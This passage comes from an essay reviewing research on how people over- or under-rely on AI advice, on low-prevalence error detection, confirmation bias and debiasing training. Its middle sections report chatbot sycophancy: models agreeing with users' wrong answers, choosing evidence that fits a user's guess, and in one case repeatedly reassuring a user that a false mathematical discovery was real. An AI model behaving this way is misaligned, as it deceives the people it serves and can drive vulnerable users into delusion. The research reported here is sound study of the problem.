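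The second half of the prediction failed. In Study 3, which reminded people of the payment rule at every question, payment raised suspended judgement from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. The increases were similar in Study 4, although the increase without AI could have been due to chance. In Study 2, payment had no clear effect in either group. None of the three studies found a significant difference between payment's effect with AI and its effect without AI. But their estimates are imprecise, and the one from Study 3 is compatible with AI having halved the effect.

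In Study 2, people could decline a question without losing money, but those with AI still answered far too often. They got 17% of the questions right and 81% wrong, declined 2%, and lost an average of 6.4 cents per question. People without AI lost an average of 1.3 cents.

Payment made people more careful with the advice. In Study 2, they asked for it on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and the share they got right rose from 10% to 17%. In Study 4, they couldn't avoid seeing the advice, but payment still doubled their accuracy, from 7% to 14%, so they must have rejected it more often. When there was no AI in that study, payment made no difference to accuracy, presumably because people couldn't recall details they had never noticed, even for money.

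Shaw and Nave found a larger improvement in their third experiment, in which some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each question whether they had been right.

| Group | Rejected wrong AI answers | Rejected right AI answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 20% | 12% | 0.3 |
| Payment and feedback | 42% | 8% | 1.2 |

People who received payment and feedback also rejected fewer of the right answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Because the same people received both, the experiment can't show whether payment or feedback helped. The questions may also explain why the gain was larger than in Marcoccia and colleagues' studies. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer about the bat and ball can check the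 arithmetic, but they can't work out what Monica drives by thinking harder.

### When it makes sense to defer

Nobody can check everything, and following a source that is usually right is often the best policy. Shaw and Nave accept this, and their results illustrate it. Their chatbot was wrong half the time, yet people with access to it answered slightly more questions correctly than people without it. If people behaved the same way regardless of its accuracy, they would answer more questions correctly with access whenever the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would answer about 67% of the questions correctly, compared with 46% on their own.

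Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain why people stopped suspending judgement, because the advice in their study was almost always wrong. But participants had no way of knowing that, since the researchers never showed them the model's name or its record on such questions. The researchers also tested three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on Monica's vehicle but were often right about the other films. A participant who assumed that chatbots get about three in four such questions right would have reported roughly the same confidence as participants did in Study 2.

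The experiments therefore show what can happen when people apply a reasonable general opinion of AI to a subject on which it is unreliable. They don't show how often that happens in ordinary use, and Marcoccia and colleagues say no one has yet tested whether suspended judgement would fall as far if the advice were usually correct. The people in Shaw and Nave's experiments had less excuse, because the questions contained everything needed to find the error. Without payment and feedback, they rejected wrong answers hardly more often than right ones.

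### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A more reliable system gives fewer wrong answers, but people may miss a larger share of them. Psychologists who study visual search call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first demonstrated it by asking people to look for a target in a series of images. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

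*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security staff, and that researchers have found it hard to reduce. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of rounds of a smartphone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, a shift in criterion of about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

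Someone who only wants to make as few mistakes as possible should behave this way. If 1% of answers were wrong, the hypothetical reviewer from the beginning, with a d′ of 1.28, would make the fewest mistakes with a criterion of about 3.6. The reviewer would then catch only about one in every 600 wrong answers, so reading the answers would be almost pointless. The low-prevalence effect is harmful because a missed tumour or weapon is usually much worse than a false alarm.

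The studies that Caruso and colleagues combined are all about visual search, so they don't establish that people who read AI answers miss more errors when errors are rare. The effect may be weaker for chatbot users, who seldom learn whether they judged an answer correctly. In the visual search studies, the effect was larger when people got such feedback after every image, because it kept reminding them how rare the targets were. In some sorting tasks, people without feedback even do the opposite and start to count doubtful cases as targets. But users who fail to notice a chatbot's mistakes will think it makes very few, which could make them even less watchful.

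In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists read mammograms that an AI system or another person had already assessed. The study included more cancers than ordinary screening would, and the researchers warn that this may have made the radiologists more vigilant and more likely to correct errors. Experiments in which a chatbot is wrong half the time may also make people more vigilant than they would normally be.

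Extra reviewers may help less than expected. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people who label images of blood cells, which developers can use to train AI. It notes that people who all see few abnormal cells may develop the same bias and miss the same ones, so combining their judgements won't necessarily correct the errors.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

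In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other evidence. It can lead to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the aid didn't report it. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people relied less on such aids and made fewer errors of commission when they were accountable for accuracy. Marcoccia and colleagues see a parallel in their own results on payment.

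Other research has found that people usually give too little weight to advice from other people. They move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, according to a review that Marcoccia and colleagues cite, when moving halfway would often be more accurate. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described algorithm aversion, in which people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake they would forgive in a person. But in 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported algorithm appreciation, a preference for advice from an algorithm over advice from a person.

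In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to errors by a generative AI tool. They showed 577 people ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents for each success. Anyone who bid at least as much as a randomly chosen price could use the tool, and paid that price rather than their bid, so it was in people's interest to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

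| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Expected winnings at that success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

As expected, people bid less after seeing more failures. But their bids fell by only 6 cents while the expected winnings fell by 20, and the gap between bids and expected winnings was widest for the best tool. People seem to have relied too little on a good tool. Some of their caution may have been sensible, because they had to write their own instructions for the tool and might have doubted that they could do it well. The bids also measure only willingness to use the tool, not whether people would notice its errors. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complicated ones, but found no significant difference in the bids.

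Whether people trust AI too much or too little may depend partly on whether they have already committed to an answer. The people in Berger and colleagues' datasets had already committed to one, and they rejected most of the correct advice that contradicted it. In the *EduPanel* study, experts could revise their own ratings after seeing the AI's, but they changed only 17% of them when the AI was right and 21% when it was wrong. When the AI was right, many of the experts' ratings may already have agreed with it and needed no change. Shaw and Nave's participants could consult the chatbot before working anything out, and they followed it most of the time. These studies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive, but people who have already formed a view can at least compare the AI's answer with it.

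## How biases protect a mistaken belief, and how chatbots feed them

The view someone forms before consulting an AI may also be wrong, and people tend to look for evidence in ways that don't expose the error. A chatbot that agrees with whatever its user believes makes the error even harder to discover.

### Testing only the cases that fit

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known demonstration in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers, telling them each time whether their set fitted. Someone who guesses "even numbers that go up by two" will typically try 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, and get a yes both times. The actual rule was that the numbers had to increase, so no set that followed the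 guess could have exposed the mistake. Trying 1-2-3 would have exposed it, because those numbers break the guessed rule but still get a yes.

Psychologists call this habit a positive test strategy. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) point out that it isn't inherently irrational, an argument that goes back to Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha (1987). When something is rare, looking where you expect to find it is the quickest way to learn that you are mistaken. Suppose a forest contains 1,000 mushrooms, of which 10 are red and 10 are poisonous, but only five are both. If someone believes that the red ones are the poisonous ones, testing a red mushroom has a 50% chance of showing that the belief is wrong, while testing one of the others has about a 0.5% chance.

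The strategy fails when the guess is narrower than the truth, as in Wason's task. Everything that fits the guess then also fits the real rule, so the answer is always yes. People take each yes as support for their guess, although the wider rule would give the same answer. The commuter with the late Mondays would make the same mistake by keeping a record of Mondays only. About half of them would be late, but the record would not show that Tuesdays are just as bad.

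People search for information in the same way. Batista and Griffiths describe research by Eugina Leung and Oleg Urminsky, who found that people often type something like "caffeine health risks" rather than the neutral "caffeine health effects". The search engine returns what they asked for, and they don't notice that their question was one-sided.

### Why people miss their own biases

People notice this mistake much more easily in others than in themselves. The bias blind spot is the belief that one is less prone to bias than other people. A common explanation is that people judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by looking inward, where bias is rarely visible. For example, someone who has tested a guess four times and got four yeses remembers checking it carefully, so may not suspect bias.

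Intelligence doesn't seem to reduce the bias blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, examined blind spots for several classic biases and found that none were smaller in people with higher cognitive ability or a more reflective style of thinking. If anything, people with higher ability had larger blind spots.

A New Yorker article presented this finding as evidence that clever people are more biased. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrects that reading by pointing out that West and colleagues themselves say most biases are weaker in more able people. Able people who claim to be less biased than average may therefore be partly right, which could explain some of their larger blind spot. But West and colleagues also found that people without a blind spot were no better at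 avoiding the biases. People can know they are as biased as everyone else without knowing which of their beliefs are wrong.

### When a chatbot chooses the evidence

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the word sycophancy for excessive flattery and validation as well as agreement. Sycophancy comes partly from training, because developers adjust a model according to people's ratings, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In a 2025 study that Batista and Griffiths cite, a remark such as "I believe the answer is X" led models from seven families to accept a wrong answer 64% of the time on average.

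Batista and Griffiths adapted Wason's task to see what this does to people's beliefs. Their 557 participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The rule this time was that all three numbers were even. Wason's participants had chosen their own test cases, but here the chatbot chose them, and the chatbot's instructions differed between groups.

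| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Participants who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule about a fifth as often as those who saw random sequences, and they became more confident. Most people who saw random sequences also failed, but their confidence fell sharply, so they had some idea that they had failed. That drop is a little uncertain, because 16% of the random-sequence group left before giving a final rating, compared with 2% of those whose chatbot fitted sequences to their guess.

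Random sequences may have worked best because they disproved more guesses. Three different numbers in random order increase only one time in six, so most people would soon have seen a sequence that didn't increase. A sequence like 2-8-14 disproves "goes up by two" but still fits the wrong guess "increasing even numbers".

Flattery seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples. A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to validate their thinking enthusiastically, and 11.8% of them found the rule, no fewer than with the ordinary chatbot. The chatbot that chose examples to fit people's guesses was instructed to show only sequences that obeyed the true rule, so it could mislead people without showing them anything false.

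Batista and Griffiths conclude that the ordinary chatbot behaved much like the one instructed to confirm. Their test was lenient. They would have counted the two as similar even if the share of people who found the rule had differed by up to about 12 percentage points, which is twice the share who found it with the ordinary chatbot. The contrast with random sequences is much stronger evidence. But the task was abstract, and participants had no reason to care which rule was right.

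### How true facts can mislead a careful reasoner

Batista and Griffiths argue that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead people even if they have no confirmation bias of their own. Their argument uses Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to change a belief in the light of new evidence:

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

Here p(h) is how probable a hypothesis h seemed before the evidence d, and p(d | h) is how probable that evidence would be if h were true. A neutral chatbot draws its examples from the world as it is, while a sycophantic one draws them from p(d | h\*), the evidence we would expect if the user's stated hypothesis, h\*, were true. A user who mistakes these for neutral examples will become more confident in h\* even while applying the rule correctly.

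Suppose many users each give a false theory a 30% chance and its rival 70%. In each message, a user states one of the two theories, with a probability equal to their current confidence in it. If the chatbot keeps supplying examples that match the stated theory, about 30% of the users will eventually become certain of the false theory and the rest of its rival. The shares would be the same if the theory were true, so the users as a group have learned nothing about which theory is right, even though each feels that the evidence has settled the question.

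Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated such conversations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The user starts undecided between a true and a false answer. In each round, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two facts and reports one. Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the true answer, and each report multiplies the user's odds for the answer it supports by 1.5. Once one answer is 12 reports ahead, the user is more than 99% sure of it. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic delusional spiral when the user reaches 99% confidence in the false answer within 100 rounds.

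Such spirals happen in under 1% of conversations with an impartial chatbot, but in half of conversations with one that always flatters and is free to invent facts. Restricting the flattering chatbot to true facts makes spirals rarer but doesn't eliminate them. An impartial chatbot reports a fact that favours the false answer 40% of the time. A chatbot that looks for support for a user's false opinion can find a true fact that fits 64% of the time, because it has two facts to choose from and only one has to fit. With ten facts, it could do so 99% of the time. In the two-fact version, if the chatbot always flatters, users who are less than about 71% sure of the false answer drift towards the truth on average, while surer users drift further from it.

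The "ideal" user in these simulations reasons correctly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues therefore also simulated a user who suspects sycophancy and tries to estimate it from the replies. These users went wrong much less often, but sycophancy could still mislead them. Spirals were most common at moderate levels of sycophancy when the chatbot could invent facts, because users could detect heavy sycophancy. If the chatbot could state only true facts, spirals became more common as sycophancy increased, probably because a selection of true facts leaves fewer signs of bias.

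The danger to these informed users can't be very large. If they start out undecided and have an accurate picture of how the chatbot might behave, they will wrongly reach 99% confidence in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the degrees of sycophancy they consider possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small increase matters when a billion people use chatbots.

The simulations vary how often the chatbot flatters. Chandra and colleagues estimate the real rate at 50% to 70%, based on a 2025 study of medical and mathematical questions. That study classed 58% of cases as sycophantic, but the models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in only 15%. Harmful sycophancy may therefore be much less common than the estimate suggests.

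*Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) objects that existing models of such spirals include only the chatbot's influence on the user. Most people also hear from friends, colleagues and other sources that may disagree with them. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a model in which outside evidence can reverse a false belief if the evidence is strong and authentic enough.

### A false mathematical discovery

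The New York Times investigation *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (Hill and Freedman, 2025) describes the case of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT a question about mathematics. Over three weeks and nearly 300 hours of conversation, he came to believe that he had discovered a revolutionary theory that could break encryption and make levitation possible. He contacted cybersecurity agencies and became convinced that he was under surveillance. He also had doubts and asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and it reassured him each time.

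Brooks told Michigan Public (2026) that he had no history of mental health problems. According to its report, he became less certain when no one responded to him. He stopped believing in the discovery after he took ChatGPT's claims to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which eventually told him that the discovery wasn't possible. When he confronted ChatGPT, it replied that none of it was real. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that he is now suing OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

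Brooks did check his belief, but for weeks he checked it with the chatbot that had produced it. Fifty reassurances from the same conversation are little better as evidence than one. Gemini had taken no part in that conversation, which may matter more than any difference between the two products. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a later test in which researchers from City University of New York and King's College London simulated a user with symptoms of psychosis. Gemini and Grok encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model didn't.

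Records of other cases show some of the same features. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots in such conversations typically encouraged users' belief in their own greatness, and that users and chatbots exchanged affectionate language. In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), 29% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion, compared with 15% of the users'. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the messages better than one in which chatbots had no influence on users. This suggests that the chatbots influenced users, but the study was not a randomized experiment, and something else that changed during the conversations might have affected both sides.

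The logs come from people who had been through a spiral, so we can't use them to estimate how common spirals are. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 documented cases. Many more must be undocumented, but ChatGPT alone had about 900 million weekly users by February 2026.

### What sycophantic advice does on average

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested ordinary advice and found the opposite of a spiral. In the experiment, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, and others decided without one.

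The chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, in an agreeable, flattering tone. Yet the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with the group that had no chatbot. Accuracy also improved slightly on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% had expected the gap to grow.

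Another group used a chatbot told to be even more sycophantic. The gap shrank less than with the ordinary chatbot, so sycophancy had an effect, but people still didn't move further apart than they did without any advice. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot raised enough points people hadn't considered to outweigh its bias. That would also explain why the result differed from Batista and Griffiths's experiment. A chatbot that gives six opposing arguments for every ten supporting ones still offers the user reasons to reconsider, whereas participants in the number game might see only sequences that fitted their guess.

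These results are good evidence against the idea that sycophantic advice usually makes people more extreme. They are less informative about a case like Brooks's, because participants had formed their leanings only moments earlier and discussed each decision once. A person who has spent weeks on a theory and told other people about it has more to lose by giving it up.

Training chatbots to stop giving way to users may also weaken their ability to take in new information, which they need because users' corrections are sometimes right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that sycophancy and this ability rely on partly overlapping components inside the model.

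### People who don't feel the need for correction

People can be overconfident without a flattering chatbot or a grand theory. In the first of two studies in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population, but overestimated their scores by about four points, or a fifth of the test. A second study with 452 people gave similar results. Participants had a reason to be honest, because the researchers promised extra pay for accurate estimates, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. Most participants asked ChatGPT only once per question, which looks much like the cognitive surrender Shaw and Nave describe.

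Normally the people who do worst on such a test overestimate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. This pattern disappeared when people used AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of this research, concludes that AI separates how good people's work looks from how well they understand it. Part of the change may have a simpler explanation. If most people paste the question into ChatGPT and copy the answer, their scores depend mainly on ChatGPT, and a low score is no longer a good sign of weak reasoning.

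People who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI and how to use it judged their own performance less accurately and tended to overestimate it more. This doesn't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident, because people who tend to rate themselves highly will do so for both their knowledge of AI and their test score, which would produce the same correlation. But the result does suggest that people who feel competent with AI still need to check its output.

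Overconfidence can also make people reject good advice. Koch describes an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own ability relied too little on an AI system's recommendations.

Warning people about sycophancy changes their view of the chatbot more than their view of themselves. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those people trusted the chatbot slightly less and found it slightly less objective than people who saw no banner. But they were about as sure that they had been right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. The experiment could have missed a small effect,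 but probably not one large enough to matter much.

One explanation Ibrahim and colleagues suggest is that people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them, which is the bias blind spot again. A reader can believe the banner and still think the chatbot is right about this particular quarrel.

People who check a belief only when they feel doubtful will therefore often fail to check it when they most need to. In the number game, the people who used the ordinary chatbot were the least likely to find the rule, but they became more confident. It is safer to decide in advance when to check and what result would count against the belief. For instance, a person with a theory could plan to show it to someone who knows the subject before acting on it, however certain it seems by then.

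## Whether scepticism can be taught

Schools, universities and intelligence agencies have tried to teach people to check their beliefs. People can do well on the day of a lesson and forget it within a month. They may apply it only to problems like the ones they practised, or come away doubting true claims as well as false ones. The value of a training study therefore depends on when the researchers tested people, how closely the test resembled the lesson, and whether the test included true claims.

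### Teaching people about small samples

A large random sample is likely to resemble its population more closely than a small one does, a principle known as the law of large numbers. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, tested whether a lesson of about 25 minutes would lead people to use this principle. In one of their problems, a man named Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better. A good answer is that Keith has seen far fewer plays than the old man.

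The 347 participants were adults and high school students from New Jersey. One group read about the law and watched an experimenter draw samples of 1, 4 and 25 gumballs from an urn. A second group read three worked examples, and a third did both. A fourth read only a one-sentence definition with a brief illustration, and a fifth had no training. The last column of the table is the product of the first two.

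| Training | Answers that used statistical ideas | Share of those that used them well | Good statistical answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% | 23% |
| Definition only | 44% | 58% | 25% |
| Rule and gumballs | 56% | 67% | 37% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% | 35% |
| Both | 64% | 71% | 46% |

The full lesson doubled the share of good answers, while the definition alone made almost no difference. The worked examples all involved measurable things, such as sports results, but helped just as much with problems about lotteries and personal impressions. A second experiment with 166 students varied the kind of example and had the same result.

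Participants took these tests straight after the lesson, and the trained ones were told that the law of large numbers might help. In a 1991 study, Fong and Nisbett tested some people two weeks after the lesson. This group still did better than untrained people, but by then they did best on the kind of problem they had practised.

Fong and colleagues also checked whether people had merely learned to complain about small samples. In seven problems, the conclusion rested on a sample that was large enough, though sometimes biased. On four of these, trained people were no more likely than untrained people to call the sample too small. On the other three, about 16% of trained people did so, compared with about 10% of untrained people. Training therefore made people slightly too ready to object, but that alone would not have improved their answers, so they must also have learned something.

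In the most demanding test, Fong and colleagues telephoned 193 men taking an introductory statistics course, half in the first week of term and half in the last, supposedly for a survey about sport. One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A good answer is that winning the award takes luck as well as skill, and the luck is unlikely to last. Of the students called in the first week, 16% gave a statistical explanation, compared with 37% of those called in the last.

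The students did not know that the call was connected to their course, so this is good evidence that the teaching transferred. It is weaker evidence that the teaching had a large effect. At the end of term, only 38% of the statistical explanations were good, and about one student in seven explained the pattern well. Answers to a question about batting averages also improved, but answers to two other questions did not.

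Longer training can have a larger effect. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, compared postgraduate training in four subjects and found that psychology and medicine produced large improvements in reasoning about everyday evidence, while chemistry produced none. Chemists can usually control their experiments, but psychologists and doctors have to deal with people who vary and causes that are hard to separate, so they get more practice at this kind of reasoning.

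### Whether the effects last and reach real decisions

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared two short ways of teaching people about biases. One was a 30-minute video that explained three biases, gave examples and suggested remedies. The other was a detective game lasting about an hour. Players made decisions in situations likely to produce the same biases, then learned how biased their decisions had been and practised on further problems.

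The first experiment covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot and the fundamental attribution error, which is explaining people's behaviour by their character while overlooking their situation. The second covered three others, including anchoring, in which the first number people see sways their judgement. Participants took tests before the training, immediately afterwards, and again eight weeks later in the first experiment or 12 weeks later in the second.

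| Training | Fall in bias score at once | Fall in bias score at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% | 35% |
| Video, first experiment | 19% | 20% |
| Game, second experiment | 32% | 24% |
| Video, second experiment | 26% | 19% |

Two or three months is a long time for the effect of a single session to last. The game also reduced confirmation bias on types of problem it had not taught. However, neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the drop in bias may have come from having taken a similar test before. About a fifth of the participants dropped out before the follow-up, and those who stayed may have been more interested. Participants also knew what the tests were about, and a person who has just learned that everyone underestimates their own bias can give a more modest answer on a questionnaire without making better decisions.

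*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) dealt with this last problem by presenting the test as ordinary coursework. In a university computer room, business students at HEC Paris played the detective game from the first experiment. They also had to solve a business case in one of their regular classes, and weren't told that the two were connected. Some played the game before the class and some were due to play it afterwards.

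In the case, modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, each student ran a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race on a cold day. The story and the prize money favoured racing. A graph of the temperatures at which the engine had failed was inconclusive by itself. Students had to compare it with a second graph, of races without failures, to see that the engine was almost certain to fail.

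Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2% wrongly chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 trained students, still a majority. The article describes trained students as 29% less likely to make the wrong choice, but the two percentages imply a relative fall of 19%, the figure in the journal's online abstract.

The students chose their own training sessions, so more careful people may have signed up for earlier ones. Trained students scored slightly higher on a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, though the training itself could have caused that. Sellier and colleagues controlled for these scores and for university grades, and the difference remained. It also remained when they compared only students who had played within a day or so before or after the class, but that left just 50 people.

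The case is weaker evidence about how long the effect lasted. Of the students who had trained more than six weeks earlier, 63% chose to race, compared with 57% of those who had trained within the previous 11 days. That difference could easily be due to chance, but so could the difference between the 57 students who had trained earliest and the untrained group.

The experiment doesn't show that students became more discerning, either. Withdrawing was the right answer, so a game that only made people more cautious would have produced the same result. Sellier and colleagues considered this possibility and found that students' confidence did not account for the effect of training, but confidence in a decision is different from willingness to take risks. Trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing but not significantly more against it, and they paid no more attention to temperature, the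 fact the case depended on. A second version of the case, in which the data favoured racing, would show whether training helps people follow the evidence in either direction.

A later article by the researchers on PsyPost acknowledges that the result comes from a single field experiment and needs replication.

### Asking what happens without the cause

The detective game covered three biases. *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions* (Barberia, Blanco and colleagues, 2013) describes a workshop that taught adolescents to avoid only one mistake, crediting a useless remedy because many people who took it recovered. The students first tried a bogus product and came to believe that it had improved their physical and mental abilities. The teachers then revealed the trick and explained how to test such a claim, above all by finding out how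 often people do equally well without the product.

Half the students did a computer task about fake medicines before the workshop, and half did it afterwards. Those who had already attended the workshop had a weaker illusion that the medicine worked. They also gave it to fewer patients, so they saw more patients who recovered without it.

This second change is encouraging because it improves the evidence instead of just making people more doubtful. In the earlier herbal remedy example, treating 50 of the 100 patients instead of 80 would have cut the margin of error from about 21 percentage points to about 17. A more even split makes it easier both to dismiss a useless remedy and to recognise one that works. Researchers also need to check that trained people still rate an effective medicine accurately, to rule out the possibility that training has simply made them distrustful.

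*A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs*, a study of undergraduates, notes that the original workshop and its test were very similar, since both were about a product with supposed benefits. Its students might have learned to distrust miracle products without learning to test causes in general. The undergraduate version of the workshop again reduced the illusion and also weakened certain paranormal beliefs. According to *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions*, later studies found the effect both when participants decided who received the medicine and when they only watched.

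*A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention to reduce causal illusions in high school students* tested the school workshop in a much larger trial, across dozens of Spanish schools, and reported that the illusion was still weaker six months later. This makes the workshop one of the better-tested lessons in scepticism, although the main measure is still a task about fictitious medicines rather than what students do when they are ill.

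### Finding out what others say about a source

Readers of a website seldom have the data to check a remedy against untreated cases, but they can leave the site and see what other people say about whoever runs it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew called this lateral reading after watching 10 historians, 25 Stanford undergraduates and 10 professional fact-checkers judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students often stayed on the page, where a polished logo or a scholarly tone could mislead them. The fact-checkers quickly opened new tabs, spent less time on the site and reached better conclusions.

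*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2022) tested the method in high school government classes in an American school district. Teachers gave some classes six lessons on it, while other classes followed their usual curriculum. Among the 499 students, those who had the lessons improved more at judging online sources. The students worked on the live internet, so the test was much closer to everyday use than a multiple-choice quiz.

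Lateral reading uses outside information about a site, so it can reveal differences that close reading cannot. If a lobbying group's site looks just like a university's, studying the pages more carefully won't show which is which, and a reader who becomes more suspicious will reject both. A test can detect the advantage of lateral reading only if it includes trustworthy sites as well as dubious ones.

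The method also depends on what the search turns up. In *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity* (2024), Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues asked people to search online before judging recent news stories. Searching made people more likely to believe false stories, especially when the results came from low-quality sources. Someone who copies a false headline into a search engine may find other sites repeating it. Lessons in lateral reading therefore teach students to search for the organisation behind a claim and to choose among the results.

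### Do inoculation games teach discernment?

Inoculation games are named after vaccines, on the theory that people who meet a weakened form of manipulation will resist it better later. In the best-known game, *Bad News*, the player builds up a following by spreading false stories and learns techniques such as impersonating an expert or stirring up anger. Its designers, including the psychologists Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, reported that people rated misleading posts as less reliable after playing. A later game, *Go Viral!*, applied the idea to falsehoods about Covid-19.

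Both discernment and general distrust would lower people's ratings of false posts. Many studies therefore also asked about true posts and compared the average ratings of the two kinds. That helps, but a change of criterion can widen the gap between the averages even when skill stays the same. When the hypothetical reviewer from the beginning received a warning, the gap between the share of wrong answers rejected and the share of right answers rejected grew from 40 to 48 percentage points, with no gain in sensitivity (d′).

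In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (2023), Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five earlier studies of the two games. They used a method that compares hits with false alarms across all possible cut-offs, so that a shift in criterion doesn't look like a gain in skill. When the true and false items were comparable, players were no better at telling them apart after the game. They had mainly become more likely to call any item false. That could do more harm than good where most of the news people see is true.

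A group that included Roozenbeek and van der Linden responded to the criticism in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024). They reported that players' discernment improved when they also practised judging items and learned whether they had been right. This answers the criticism by improving the training, so it doesn't show that the original games were enough on their own.

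Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), again including van der Linden, then used signal detection theory to combine 33 experiments on inoculation. They found that it made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious in general. This is the strongest evidence for the approach. But the experiments covered several kinds of inoculation, including short videos, and the average effect can be positive even if some games mostly teach distrust, so both findings could be correct. Because several of the researchers helped to develop the interventions, a large trial by an independent group would be particularly useful.

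### Why some lessons transfer better than others

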